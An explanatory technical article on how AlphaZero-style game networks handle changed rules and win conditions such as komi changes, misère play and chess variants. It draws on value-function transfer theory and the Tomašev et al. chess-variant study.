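# How AlphaZero-style networks cope with changed rules and win conditions

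## How AlphaZero-style systems play, and where the win condition enters

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. Within 24 hours of training, it played at a superhuman level in all three. Many later programs follow its design, including Leela Chess Zero and the Go program KataGo.

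Each AlphaZero-style system has a neural network that has learned from millions of finished games to estimate who will win from a given position under the rules used in those games. But rules vary. Go players change the number of points that compensate White for moving second, strong players give weaker ones a head start, and people have long proposed variants of chess. How well a trained network copes with such a change depends on how the win condition (the rule that decides who has won a finished game) got into the program.

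### The loop

The network takes a position *s* as input. Its policy head assigns a probability to each legal move, and its value head estimates the expected result *z* of the game as a single number *v*, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

The policy head plays decent moves even without search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Always playing the network's most probable move earned an Elo rating of 3,055, while the same network with search reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

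That search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions one simulation at a time. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. Each one starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position on the way it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average of all the evaluations the search has collected so far from positions beyond move *a*. P(s, a) is the policy head's probability for the move. N(s, a) counts the visits to it, and the sum under the root counts the visits to all moves *b* from the same position. The constant c sets how much the search explores; *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced KataGo, used 1.1. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability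 and few visits so far.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, trying move A 60 times and move B 5 times, and that c is 1. A has probability 0.5 and an average value of 0.1, while B has probability 0.1 and an average value of 0.2. A's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 10/61, about 0.18, and B's is 0.2 + 0.1 × 10/6, about 0.37. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the policy head gave A five times the probability.

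When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy output supplies P for the new moves, and the program includes *v* in the average of every move along the path. If the walk reaches a finished game, ordinary code that implements the rules scores the position, and the program uses that exact result instead of *v*. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits after the search.

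Self-play turns all this into training data. The search chooses the moves for both sides, and at the end the rules code scores the final position to give *z*. Every position of the game then becomes a training example with two targets. The value head learns to predict *z*, and the policy head learns to predict π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. In symbols, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

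(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where p is the vector of move probabilities and the last term (with a different constant c) keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games. Since the search usually finds better moves than the raw policy head, the policy head always has something stronger to imitate.

In the 2017 runs, AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess and 21 million of Go. It needed a separate network for each game, as the later journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), also makes clear. The method is general, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

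### Terms from Go and chess

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. Two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, as defined in University of Alberta course notes, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. Territory scoring, the Japanese method, counts surrounded empty points and captured stones, but not living stones on the board.

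According to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, the two methods usually agree to within one point. They can differ by more when one player passes while the other fills in her own territory, which loses points under territory scoring but not under area scoring. Programs mostly train on Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact form of area scoring that scores any final position mechanically, so players don't have to agree on which stones are dead.

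Komi is the bonus White receives because Black moves first. The US Go Congress' *Rules and Guidelines* set it at 7.5 points in even games and 0.5 in handicap games, and the half point rules out ties. Changing komi changes the win condition but not the legal moves. To win, Black needs a lead of at least eight points on the board when komi is 7.5, but only one point when it is 0.5.

The ko rule forbids a capture that would restore the previous board position. Superko rules extend the ban to all earlier positions. Positional superko compares only the stones, while situational superko also compares whose turn it is. Suicide means playing a stone that leaves one's own group without an empty neighbouring point. Tromp-Taylor rules allow suicide and remove the group, but most programs play without suicide, according to the University of Alberta.

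Handicap stones are extra black stones on the board before White's first move. Rule sets differ in how many extra points they give White in return. For N handicap stones, some give none, some give N − 1 and some give N.

Chess has no komi, but it has odds, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. It also has variants, which change one or more of the standard rules. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) examined nine of them in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. Eight mainly change which moves are legal, for instance by abolishing castling or by letting players capture their own pieces. The ninth changes how a finished game is scored. Stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this variant the player who forces it wins, as in Shatranj, a medieval ancestor of chess. A misère version goes further and makes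 the usual winning condition a losing one.

### Four places for one rule

In a program of this kind the win condition turns up in as many as four places.

1. The scoring code. It gives the exact result of any finished game that the search reaches, and during training it also produces *z*. It includes some housekeeping that no rulebook contains: AlphaZero's chess and shogi games counted as draws once they passed a maximum length.
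2. The value head. Every training target for *v* came out of the scoring code, so the weights have absorbed the win condition along with everything else about the game.
3. The policy head. The code never touches it directly. But it imitates the visit counts of a search that preferred moves with high Q, and Q averages the value head's estimates and the exact results. A habit such as playing safe when half a point ahead comes from a particular definition of "ahead".
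4. Any input that describes the rules. Here designs differ.

AlphaZero's Go network had no such input for komi. It received 17 planes, which are grids of numbers the size of the board: eight with the recent positions of one player's stones, eight with the other's, and one with the colour to play. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, the last plane is there because komi cannot be observed from the stones. The colour shows which side will receive the bonus, but the input does not include the bonus's size. That is left implicit in the weights by training under one fixed komi.

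The chess network did receive some information about rules, such as whether each side may still castle and how many moves have passed without progress (fifty make a draw). But these inputs only describe the state of the game under fixed rules. If a network was trained only with a limit of fifty, its inputs won't show that the limit has changed to a hundred. KataGo's network, by contrast, takes komi and several rule settings as inputs.

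Now suppose an engineer edits the scoring code and leaves the network alone. The weights stay the same, and where the input says nothing about the win condition, so do both outputs for every position. Only the exact results at finished games change. If a share *f* of the simulations through some move end in finished games, that move's average is

Q = f · (average exact result) + (1 − f) · (average network estimate)

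and the edit reaches only the first part. Take a Go position at move 50 and lower komi from 7.5 to 0.5. Unless both players pass at once, which the policy head makes very improbable, no simulation gets anywhere near the end of the game, so *f* is practically zero. Apart from random variation, the search returns the same visit counts and plays the same move as before, seven points of komi notwithstanding.

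The search copes better with a changed win condition near the end of the game. In a chess endgame where stalemate now wins, a search that finds a stalemate two moves ahead will score it as a win and steer towards it. Twenty moves earlier, the value head still rates the same plan as leading to a draw. The old estimate can also end a game before the new scoring code runs. AlphaGo Zero resigned once its search value fell below a threshold, and if a program resigns because of a value learned under the old komi, its game is never scored under the new one.

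Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developers corrected their rules code, which had handled a rare position with two kos differently from the Japanese rules. They warn in their documentation that networks trained before the correction may still misjudge such positions in the corrected program, so users need both a current version and a current network. They also expect a network trained under simple ko rules to work fine, without retraining, in a program that bans one particular kind of repetition. This is a developer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems reasonable, because an unchanged network does little harm when the changed rule hardly ever decides a game. A change to komi, by contrast, affects every game, and a misère rule reverses every result.

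### Amortized values and retargetability

In principle, a computer could find the true value of any position by playing out every continuation, scoring each ending and working backwards. This takes an instant for noughts and crosses but is infeasible for chess or Go, so AlphaZero-style systems use the value head's learned estimate instead. The value head is an amortized value function. The term "amortized", borrowed from accounting, means that the large computation done once in training is spread over all the positions the network later evaluates. The drawback is that the win condition is built into the estimates during training.

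Retargetability is the degree to which a system can competently pursue a new goal without retraining. The noughts-and-crosses solver is fully retargetable, because if three in a row is scored as a loss instead of a win, it plays the misère game perfectly from its next move.

Older Go programs fell in between. They evaluated positions largely through rollouts, fast simulated games played to the end and scored by the code, so a new komi immediately affected every evaluation. They would have handled a misère rule less well, because the simulated players would still have chosen moves for the old goal. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined rollouts with a value network. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger, but it dropped the rollouts, so the scoring code no longer directly affected its evaluations of positions far from the end of the game.

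Silver and colleagues list the rules and the scoring method among the things someone would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero to *learn* a different game. Replacing them is enough for the training loop to eventually produce a suitable network, but not to adapt a network that has already finished training.

Game engines allow a clean test of how far a trained system can be redirected, a question that also matters for proposals to give a learned search a new goal. The goal in a game engine is a few lines of readable code, and an experimenter can change it exactly. In Go, lowering komi from 7.5 to 6.5 reverses the result only of finished games that White would have won by half a point. Matches can then measure strength under the new goal, just as a 1,000-game match measured AlphaZero's strength at ordinary chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

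A match only ranks the players who take part, though, and a newly invented game has no established engine like Stockfish to compare against. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of baselines made it hard to assess formally how strong their variant networks were, and they also relied on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. A network moved to new rules is best tested against one trained under those rules from the start.

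## Why a value trained for one win condition does not fit another

A value estimate combines how likely each result is with what each result is worth. In Go, let *m* be Black's final margin on the board before komi, π Black's policy and μ White's. The value of a position *s* for Black is

V(s) = Σ P(m | s, π, μ) · u(m)

where the sum runs over all possible margins and u(m) is the utility of each. Here a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so V is simply Black's chance of winning. At komi 7.5, u(m) is 1 for every margin of 8 or more and 0 for the rest.

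Research on animal decision-making uses the same split. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses a version that goes back to Peter Dayan. This version multiplies the time an animal can expect to spend in each future state by the reward available there. The expected times depend on the animal's policy.

A new win condition changes u. It also changes P, because players who know the new rule play differently. The total change in value is therefore a sum of two parts:

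V_new − V_old = Σ P_old · (u_new − u_old) + Σ (P_new − P_old) · u_new

The first part comes from rescoring the old games under the new rule. If komi rises from 7.5 to 9.5, the result changes only in games where Black finishes 8 or 9 points ahead before komi, so Black's value falls by the probability of those two margins. That probability can be large, since a player trained at 7.5 gains nothing by winning by more than 8. The second part is harder to estimate because it depends on how both sides would play under the new rule, which the old training games don't show.

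### From komi 7.5 to 9.5

Suppose Black can play move A or move B. After A, Black can either settle for a certain margin of +8 or gamble, which gives +20 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Move B gives +20 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. At komi 7.5, Black should play A and settle, which always wins. At komi 9.5, a margin of +8 loses, so Black should play A and gamble.

Now take three networks, each perfectly trained for its own task, and set komi to 9.5.

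| Network's output | Rating of A | Rating of B | Play at komi 9.5 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at komi 7.5 | 1 | 0.6 | A, then settles | 0 |
| Score distribution under its old play | 0 | 0.6 | B | 0.6 |
| Chance of winning, with komi as an input | 0.7 | 0.6 | A, then gambles | 0.7 |

The win-chance network has neither part of the correction and loses every game. The score network has the first part. It predicts +8 with certainty after A because it used to play that way, and the rescoring correctly turns this into a loss. It lacks the second part, which is that Black would no longer settle after A. The komi-input network has both parts.

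Searching one step deeper corrects the score network's error. The search now rates A's two continuations separately, giving settling 0 and the gamble 0.7, so A is worth 0.7 and beats B. The extra step doesn't help the win-chance network, which still rates settling at 1. That network needs a search that reaches the end of the game, whereas the score network only needs one that reaches the decision Black would now make differently.

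MCTS may need many simulations for that one step, because the policy head is out of date too. Suppose the policy head gives settling a probability of 0.99 and the gamble 0.01, and the search counts untried moves as losses until it has visited them. The search then follows the selection formula and visits the settled line about a hundred times, scoring it as a loss each time, before it first tries the gamble. Those visits use about an eighth of AlphaZero's simulations for a move.

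The score network underrates Black's position in this example, but White's choices can also make it overrate Black. Suppose White can either accept a margin of +8 for Black or start a fight that gives Black +20 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. At komi 7.5, White loses by accepting and so fights, and the score network learns to predict +20 for Black with probability 0.8. Rescoring that prediction at komi 9.5 still gives Black a 0.8 chance of winning, but Black's real chance is zero because White can now win by accepting.

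### Playing to lose

Flipping the sign of the old network's value gives the right value for a misère game only if both players keep pursuing the old goal, which in the misère game means trying to lose. The flip corrects the utilities, since every old win is now a loss, but P still describes two players who are trying to win the old game.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on an N × N board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. Draws are impossible, and John Nash proved that the first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size. In misère Hex, whoever connects their sides loses, so flipping the sign of the Hex value would predict a second-player win on every empty board. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, prove that the second player wins only when N is odd. When N is even, the first player wins both games. The Hex value of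 the empty board is therefore right for misère Hex only if it is flipped when N is odd and left unchanged when N is even.

In Nim, the unflipped value is more accurate than the flipped one for most of the game. Players take any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins in normal play and loses in misère play. Siegel's *The Misère Mex Mystery* gives the known strategy for the misère version, in which a player follows the normal strategy until their move would leave no heap larger than one, then leaves an odd number of single-object heaps. The same player therefore wins under both rules as long as some heap has two or more objects. With two heaps of two, for example, the player to move loses either way. The flipped value is wrong in all such positions and becomes right only when every heap is down to one object.

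Siegel shows that this correspondence extends to many other misère games, though he calls misère games in general "vastly more difficult" than their normal counterparts. *Advances in losing* (Plambeck, 2009) surveys the mathematics that researchers developed to extend the standard theory of such games to misère play, which would not have been necessary if they could simply reverse the sign of the normal-play values.

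### When search can make up for a stale value

Searching deeper does not by itself reduce the error. If every estimate at the edge of the search is off by at most ε, the minimax result is also off by at most ε, and it can stay that far off at any depth. Search helps when it reaches positions whose values are more reliable, either finished games or positions where the old and new rules agree on the winner. After a change of komi, there are many positions of the second kind. A two-point change hardly matters when one player is 40 points ahead, so a search that settles a large fight can get a good estimate from a network trained with the old komi.

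A program can pick the right move even if its values are wrong, as long as it ranks the moves correctly. Raising komi lowers Black's chances after every move, but the best move will often still be the best. The order changed in the worked example because +8 lies between the two komi values.

Nim is close to the best case for reusing a value trained for the old win condition. The normal-play value is already correct for misère Nim until every heap holds a single object. From then on, each turn removes exactly one heap, so the players have no real choices and a search can reach the end of the game with little compute. A program that keeps the normal-play value could therefore play misère Nim perfectly, provided it scores finished games by the misère rule and searches these endings to the finish.

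A value head trained for the opposite goal is a much bigger problem in misère Hex. With five empty cells left, there are at most 120 orders in which the players can fill them, so a modest search can cover them all, but with ten there are up to 3,628,800. Lagarias and Sleator also prove that the losing side can keep a misère game going until every cell is full, which takes 121 moves on an 11 × 11 board. For most of such a game, search reaches no finished positions and depends on that value head.

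Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, studied depth-limited search on a decision tree with seven levels, two options at each point and random costs. Some simulated agents searched to a fixed depth and then used the exact average cost of everything below, as if all later choices were random. Only the agent that searched all seven levels was certain to find the lowest-cost path. The averages at the cut-off were accurate, but for a random policy that nobody trying to minimise costs would follow. The score network in the komi example has the same problem.

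### One value function for many goals

The komi-input network is an instance of a more general idea. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed training a single function V(s, g; θ) that takes a state *s* and a goal *g*, whereas an ordinary value function takes only the state. For Go, *g* could be the komi. Under the paper's definition, a goal changes the rewards but not what the actions do, so komi and misère rules count as goals, but a ban on castling does not.

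Schaul and colleagues tested two kinds of new goal. In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, they trained a value function on a random half of all possible goals, and it reached a useful level on the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained only on goals in three of the rooms. Policy quality for goals in the fourth room was 24% (± 8%), on a scale where random moves score 0% and optimal play scores 100%. In both tests they supplied the true values as training targets, which is easier than learning from play.

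*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) attributes this kind of generalisation to the "interpolation power" of the function. By that reasoning, a network trained at komi 5.5 and 7.5 should cope with 6.5 better than with 30. A misère rule is even further from the training conditions if komi is the only goal input, because no komi value can express it.

Schaul and colleagues also tried further training on the new goals. The system did well after 1,000 samples when it started from the trained function, compared with 100,000 when it learned from scratch. A function that handles a new goal badly at first may still be a good starting point for learning it.

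### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

The score network is an instance of a different idea. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of known features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The vector φ describes what happened in the step from *s* to *s′*, and the weights w give the worth of each feature. Under a fixed policy π, the value of an action is then

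Qπ(s, a) = ψπ(s, a) · w

where ψπ, the successor features, is the expected sum of all future φ when the agent follows π. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. If the goal changes, the agent puts in the new w and gets the value of its old policy under the new goal with one multiplication.

In Go, φ can have one slot for every possible final margin. It contains only zeros until the game ends, and then a 1 in the slot for the actual margin. Without discounting, ψπ is the predicted distribution of final margins, and w specifies which margins win. Any win condition that depends only on the margin satisfies the linearity assumption. In chess, features for win, draw and loss would not be enough for the variant in which stalemate wins, because stalemates share a feature with all other draws, so no choice of weights can turn only the stalemates into wins.

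This gives the value of old policies but not yet a new one. For that, Barreto and colleagues introduce generalised policy improvement. The agent stores several policies π₁ to πₙ, evaluates all of them under the new goal, and in each state takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Qπᵢ(s, a)

They prove that the resulting policy satisfies

Qπ(s, a) ≥ max over i of Qπᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

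where ε is the largest error in the stored value estimates. If those are exact, the new policy does at least as well as the best stored policy from any starting point, and it can do better by switching between them.

Suppose the score network also stores the predictions of a player trained at komi 15.5. That player never settles for +8, which loses at that komi, so after A it gambles. At komi 9.5, its predictions give A a value of 0.7, and the combined policy plays A and then gambles, without any search or further training. If the network stores only the predictions of the player trained at komi 7.5, the guarantee still holds, but it only means that the combined policy will do no worse than that player.

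A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one. The loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) · (φ_max · min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where w describes the new task, the wⱼ describe the tasks the agent has already solved, and φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector. In short, an agent should do well on a task that resembles an old one. For komi the bound is far too loose to help. Going from 7.5 to 9.5 changes two entries of w from 1 to 0, a distance of about 1.41. Even with exact estimates and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound comes to about 283, while the actual loss can't exceed 1. Without discounting, as is usual in board games, it is infinite. In Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, the corresponding analysis starts from the largest difference in reward between two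 tasks. That doesn't help with komi either, since for a game that ends at +8 the difference is a whole win.

The 2016 experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In a four-room environment, an agent collected objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. With successor features, it earned more than twice the average return of another method that also reused old policies. On a simulated robot arm, training on 4 target positions improved performance on 8 others that the agent had never trained on. Both problems have a single agent and unchanging dynamics, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform against an opponent who adapts to the new goal.

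Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the approach has significant benefits for transfer but also "fundamental limitations". According to Piray and Daw, a central limitation is that predictions made under an old policy help with a new goal only if the new best policy is similar to the old one.

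### Later theory

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by what they learn. Direct methods learn the value for each goal, as universal value functions do. Compositional methods learn an intermediate quantity, such as successor features, and combine it with the reward afterwards. The paper divides the total error into inference, reward and approximation errors. In the komi example, the score network's utilities and predictions are both exact, so the remaining error is inference error, which arises because none of the network's stored policies gambles after A.

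Their definition of zero-shot learning excludes planning because planning creates behaviour that the learned representation doesn't contain. One step of search rescued the score network by adding such behaviour. By their definition, then, an AlphaZero-style program that searches under new rules is doing more than zero-shot transfer, even if its weights never change.

Forward-backward representations try to cover all goals in advance. The method learns a family of policies and their expected future states, so that any reward function picks out one policy from the family. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates a theorem by Touati and Ollivier that, if training is exact, the policy chosen for any bounded reward is optimal. The paper also points out that the method is generally suboptimal for goals that are not simple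 sums of rewards. A teaching program that aims to win about half its games against a pupil would have such a goal, because no single result is good or bad by itself.

Piray and Daw take another approach, linear reinforcement learning. It penalises the agent for departing from a default policy, which turns the usual chain of maximisations into a linear equation. Given new rewards at the end states, one calculation then yields new values that already account for better play later on. The results were close to optimal on the seven-level tree. But the method stores a table of how near each state is to every other, which is infeasible for Go. It also assumes that one agent makes all the choices, and the equation is no longer linear when an opponent minimises at every other turn.

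### What an opponent does to the guarantee

Generalised policy improvement can safely take the highest stored value because a lone agent can follow the policy that produced it. In a two-player game, that value also depends on the opponent's policy. It may be high only because White was playing for the old komi, as in the example where White started a fight it no longer needs.

Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, adapted the method to zero-sum games in which players take turns. They store pairs of policies, one for each side, and choose the action *a* that maximises the lowest value over the opponent's replies *b* and over all stored pairs Πᵢ. Their guarantee is

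QΠ(s, a, b) ≥ min over i of QΠᵢ(s, a, b) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

The paper describes this as doing no worse than any of the stored policies. But the inequality has a minimum where the single-agent theorem has a maximum, so it only guarantees matching the worst stored pair, apart from the error term, and adding a good pair to the store can't raise that minimum.

Amatya and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid where one player runs for an exit and the other gives chase. After training with one exit, they moved it and measured how far the value estimates were from those a standard learner reached after 2,000 games on the new task. When the exit moved one square, the transferred values were off by 0.07 before any new training, compared with 0.535 for the standard learner. When it moved five squares, the figures were 0.621 and 0.87. After 1,000 games on that task, the order had reversed, with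 0.319 for the transferred values and 0.128 for the standard learner. The comparison favours the standard learner somewhat, because its own later values are the reference, and a 25-square grid is much simpler than Go. Still, the head start shrank as the exit moved further away, and Amatya and colleagues expect the method to become less effective when the weights on the features change a lot, as they would under a misère rule, which reverses all of them.

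## Training from scratch for each rule set: AlphaZero on nine chess variants

One way to get a network that fits new rules is to train a new one from scratch. Tomašev and colleagues did this for all nine chess variants in their 2020 study, and also for ordinary chess, which they call classical. The ten networks learned in the same way under different rules, so the differences between them give an idea of how much of a network's knowledge depends on the rules of its training games.

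### The nine rule changes

| Variant | Change | Legal moves compared with classical chess |
|---|---|---|
| No-castling | No castling (a joint move of king and rook, usually to get the king to safety) | Fewer |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | Fewer |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | Fewer |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere, not just from their starting square | More |
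| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the rank after their starting rank | More |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may move back one square, but not behind their starting rank | More |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may move one square sideways | More |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | More |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins instead of drawing | The same |

Stalemate=win is the only variant that changes just the win condition. Pawn-back and Pawn-sideways also slightly adjust the fifty-move rule, because a pawn that can move back and forth could otherwise keep a game going forever.

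A network trained on classical chess could play the variants that remove moves if the program ignored the forbidden ones. Variants that add moves are a bigger problem, because the network's policy head was never trained to predict the new moves. Some of these moves are common. In games at one second per move, 94% of Torpedo games included a two-square pawn move that classical chess forbids, and sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all moves in Pawn-sideways. Self-captures appeared in about half of the Self-capture games but made up only 0.7% of the moves.

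### Training and test games

All ten networks started from random weights and trained with the same settings, for 1 million steps on batches of 4,096 positions. The search ran 800 simulations per move in self-play. To vary the games, the program added noise to the move probabilities before searching and chose each of the first 30 half-moves (single moves by either player) at random, favouring moves the search had visited more often.

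Each trained network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The program again randomised the opening, this time for 20 half-moves, because the games would otherwise have been nearly identical.

The table gives the main results. White's score is the share of games White won plus half the share of draws. Piece values are in pawns. The last column measures how much a network's opening play differs from opening play in classical chess.

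| Variant | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Opening divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | – |
| No-castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 13.19 |
| No-castling (10) | 51.0% | 50.4% | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 | 7.17 |
| Pawn one square | 51.6% | 50.3% | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 20.28 |
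| Torpedo | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 11.89 |
| Semi-torpedo | 53.6% | 50.9% | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 | 10.35 |
| Pawn-back | 51.1% | 50.1% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 | 11.70 |
| Pawn-sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 24.23 |
| Self-capture | 52.6% | 50.8% | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 5.24 |
| Stalemate=win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 2.59 |

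### White's advantage and the draw rate

The average result changes little. On the value head's scale from −1 to +1, White's score at one second corresponds to about 0.04 in classical chess, 0.06 in Stalemate=win and 0.14 in Torpedo. At one minute Torpedo still stands out, but most of the differences are too small to interpret. Classical chess and Stalemate=win are only 0.3 percentage points apart, and the standard error of a score from 1,000 games is about half a point even if nine games in ten end in draws.

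Draws became more common with longer thinking time in every variant, and Tomašev and colleagues take this as a hint that perfect play might lead to a draw in all of them. Pawn one square and Pawn-back were the most drawish. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win were the most decisive, although chess24 reports that a draw was still the most likely result even in Torpedo.

The later journal version, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, appeared in the computing magazine CACM in February 2022. It gives at least a 99.9% probability that each of these four variants has a lower draw rate than classical chess in the one-second games, and at least an 87% probability in the one-minute games. But the reduction was small for Stalemate=win, which had 2.4% fewer draws than classical chess at one second and only 0.8% fewer at one minute.

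Kramnik, who worked on the study, had expected the new rule to have a larger effect. It turns some basic endgames from draws into wins, such as certain positions with a king and pawn against a lone king. But in AlphaZero's games, the defender could usually avoid such endings or hold the position some other way.

Stalemate decided 37.2% of the games that had a winner at one second per move. That figure overstates its importance, because the program often stalemated an opponent it could just as well have checkmated. Under classical rules, this would turn a win into a draw. These stalemates aren't clear evidence of what the network learned, though, because a search that reaches the stalemate gets its exact result from the scoring code.

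A rule change can also have a small effect on average but a large one in particular positions. Tomašev and colleagues had each network except the one for Pawn one square play 1,000 games from each of four openings. The Dutch Defence was better for White in Stalemate=win than in classical chess. It was no better for White in No-castling, although that variant is also more decisive overall. In Pawn-sideways, White won every game from the Chigorin Defence in a small sample at one minute per move, whereas White's average score in that variant was close to 50%. Adding a fixed correction to the classical network's values would therefore not work, because the right correction depends on the position.

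### Piece values

To estimate what the pieces are worth, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a much simpler value function to the one-second games of each variant:

g(s) = tanh(w · d)

Here d contains a constant and the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights w minimise the squared error between g(s) and the game's result, and dividing them by the pawn's weight gives the values in the table. The real value head uses far more than piece counts, but it learns to predict the same results, so a large change in these weights suggests that it must weigh material differently too.

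For classical chess, the method gives roughly the piece values found in chess books. In Pawn-sideways, a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns, because pawns that can step sideways are much stronger. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn of value in classical chess but gains 0.2 in Pawn-sideways, where AlphaZero often made such trades. Giving up a rook for four pawns loses 1.63 pawns in classical chess but gains 0.42 in Torpedo. A value head trained on classical chess would tend to score these trades as losses in the variants where they are gains.

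Under Stalemate=win, all the other pieces lose some value relative to the pawn, most of all the rook, which falls from 5.63 to 4.76. This makes sense if an extra pawn wins more endgames. But the rook also loses value in No-castling, where the endgame rules are unchanged, and the estimates have no margins of error, so the drop may be partly noise. The values also depend on how each network plays, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule.

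### Opening moves

The policy heads differ as well. The classical network gives 38% of its probability to moving the queen's pawn two squares on the first move, while the Torpedo network gives this move 66%. The Pawn one square network gives four quiet pawn moves a combined 60%, compared with 13% from the classical network.

For whole openings, Tomašev and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

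D(p‖q) = average of [log p(s) − log q(s)] over move sequences s drawn from p

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two policy heads give to a sequence without any search. If q forbids a move that p plays, the divergence is infinite. For variants that add moves, they therefore drew the sequences from the classical network, and for variants that remove moves, from the variant's own network.

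A divergence of 2.59 means that a typical classical opening is about 13 times less probable under the Stalemate=win network than under the classical one. The study's opening trees are 20 half-moves long, so this is a factor of only about 1.14 per half-move. For Pawn-sideways, the overall factor is about 33 billion. Two classical networks trained from different random weights would also disagree somewhat, so part of the 2.59 may not be due to the stalemate rule.

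After White opens with the king's pawn, the classical network strongly favours the Berlin Defence, a solid line in which White normally castles on move four. That line is impossible without castling, and the No-castling network spreads its probability over about 40 times as many plausible continuations. The Stalemate=win network also favours the Berlin, and its main line reaches the same position after White's eleventh move as the classical network's, with two of Black's moves in a different order.

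Tomašev and colleagues also estimated how many extra moves a classical player would have to consider in each variant. They converted a policy's probabilities into an effective number of candidate moves, so that three equally probable moves count as three. They then merged the classical and variant policies, taking the higher probability for each move and rescaling, and subtracted the classical policy's number of candidates from the merged policy's. For Stalemate=win, the difference starts near zero and rises slowly during the opening. They suggest this is because some positions now lead to endgames with a different result. If so, the new win condition influences the policy more as the endgame gets closer.

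A low number here doesn't mean that the classical network would choose good moves. For the first move in Torpedo, the result is −1.8 because the classical network spreads its probability over the Torpedo network's most probable moves and several others. It still gives the Torpedo network's top move much less probability than the Torpedo network does.

### Strength and the missing match

All the games in the study are self-play games, so they don't show how the classical network would have fared under the new rules. Stalemate=win would have been the easiest case to test. With only the scoring code changed, the classical network could have played against the network trained for that variant without any retraining. A thousand such games would have taken little compute compared with the training. Going by the opening results, the classical network would probably reach the middlegame with a sound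 position and fall behind in the endgame, but how far behind is a guess.

The lack of established opponents also makes the variants harder to compare. The 2020 paper calls it reasonable to assume that the networks are similarly strong, but equally reasonable to expect that some would improve with settings adapted to their variant's game length and number of legal moves. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* also assumes comparable quality of play rather than measuring it.

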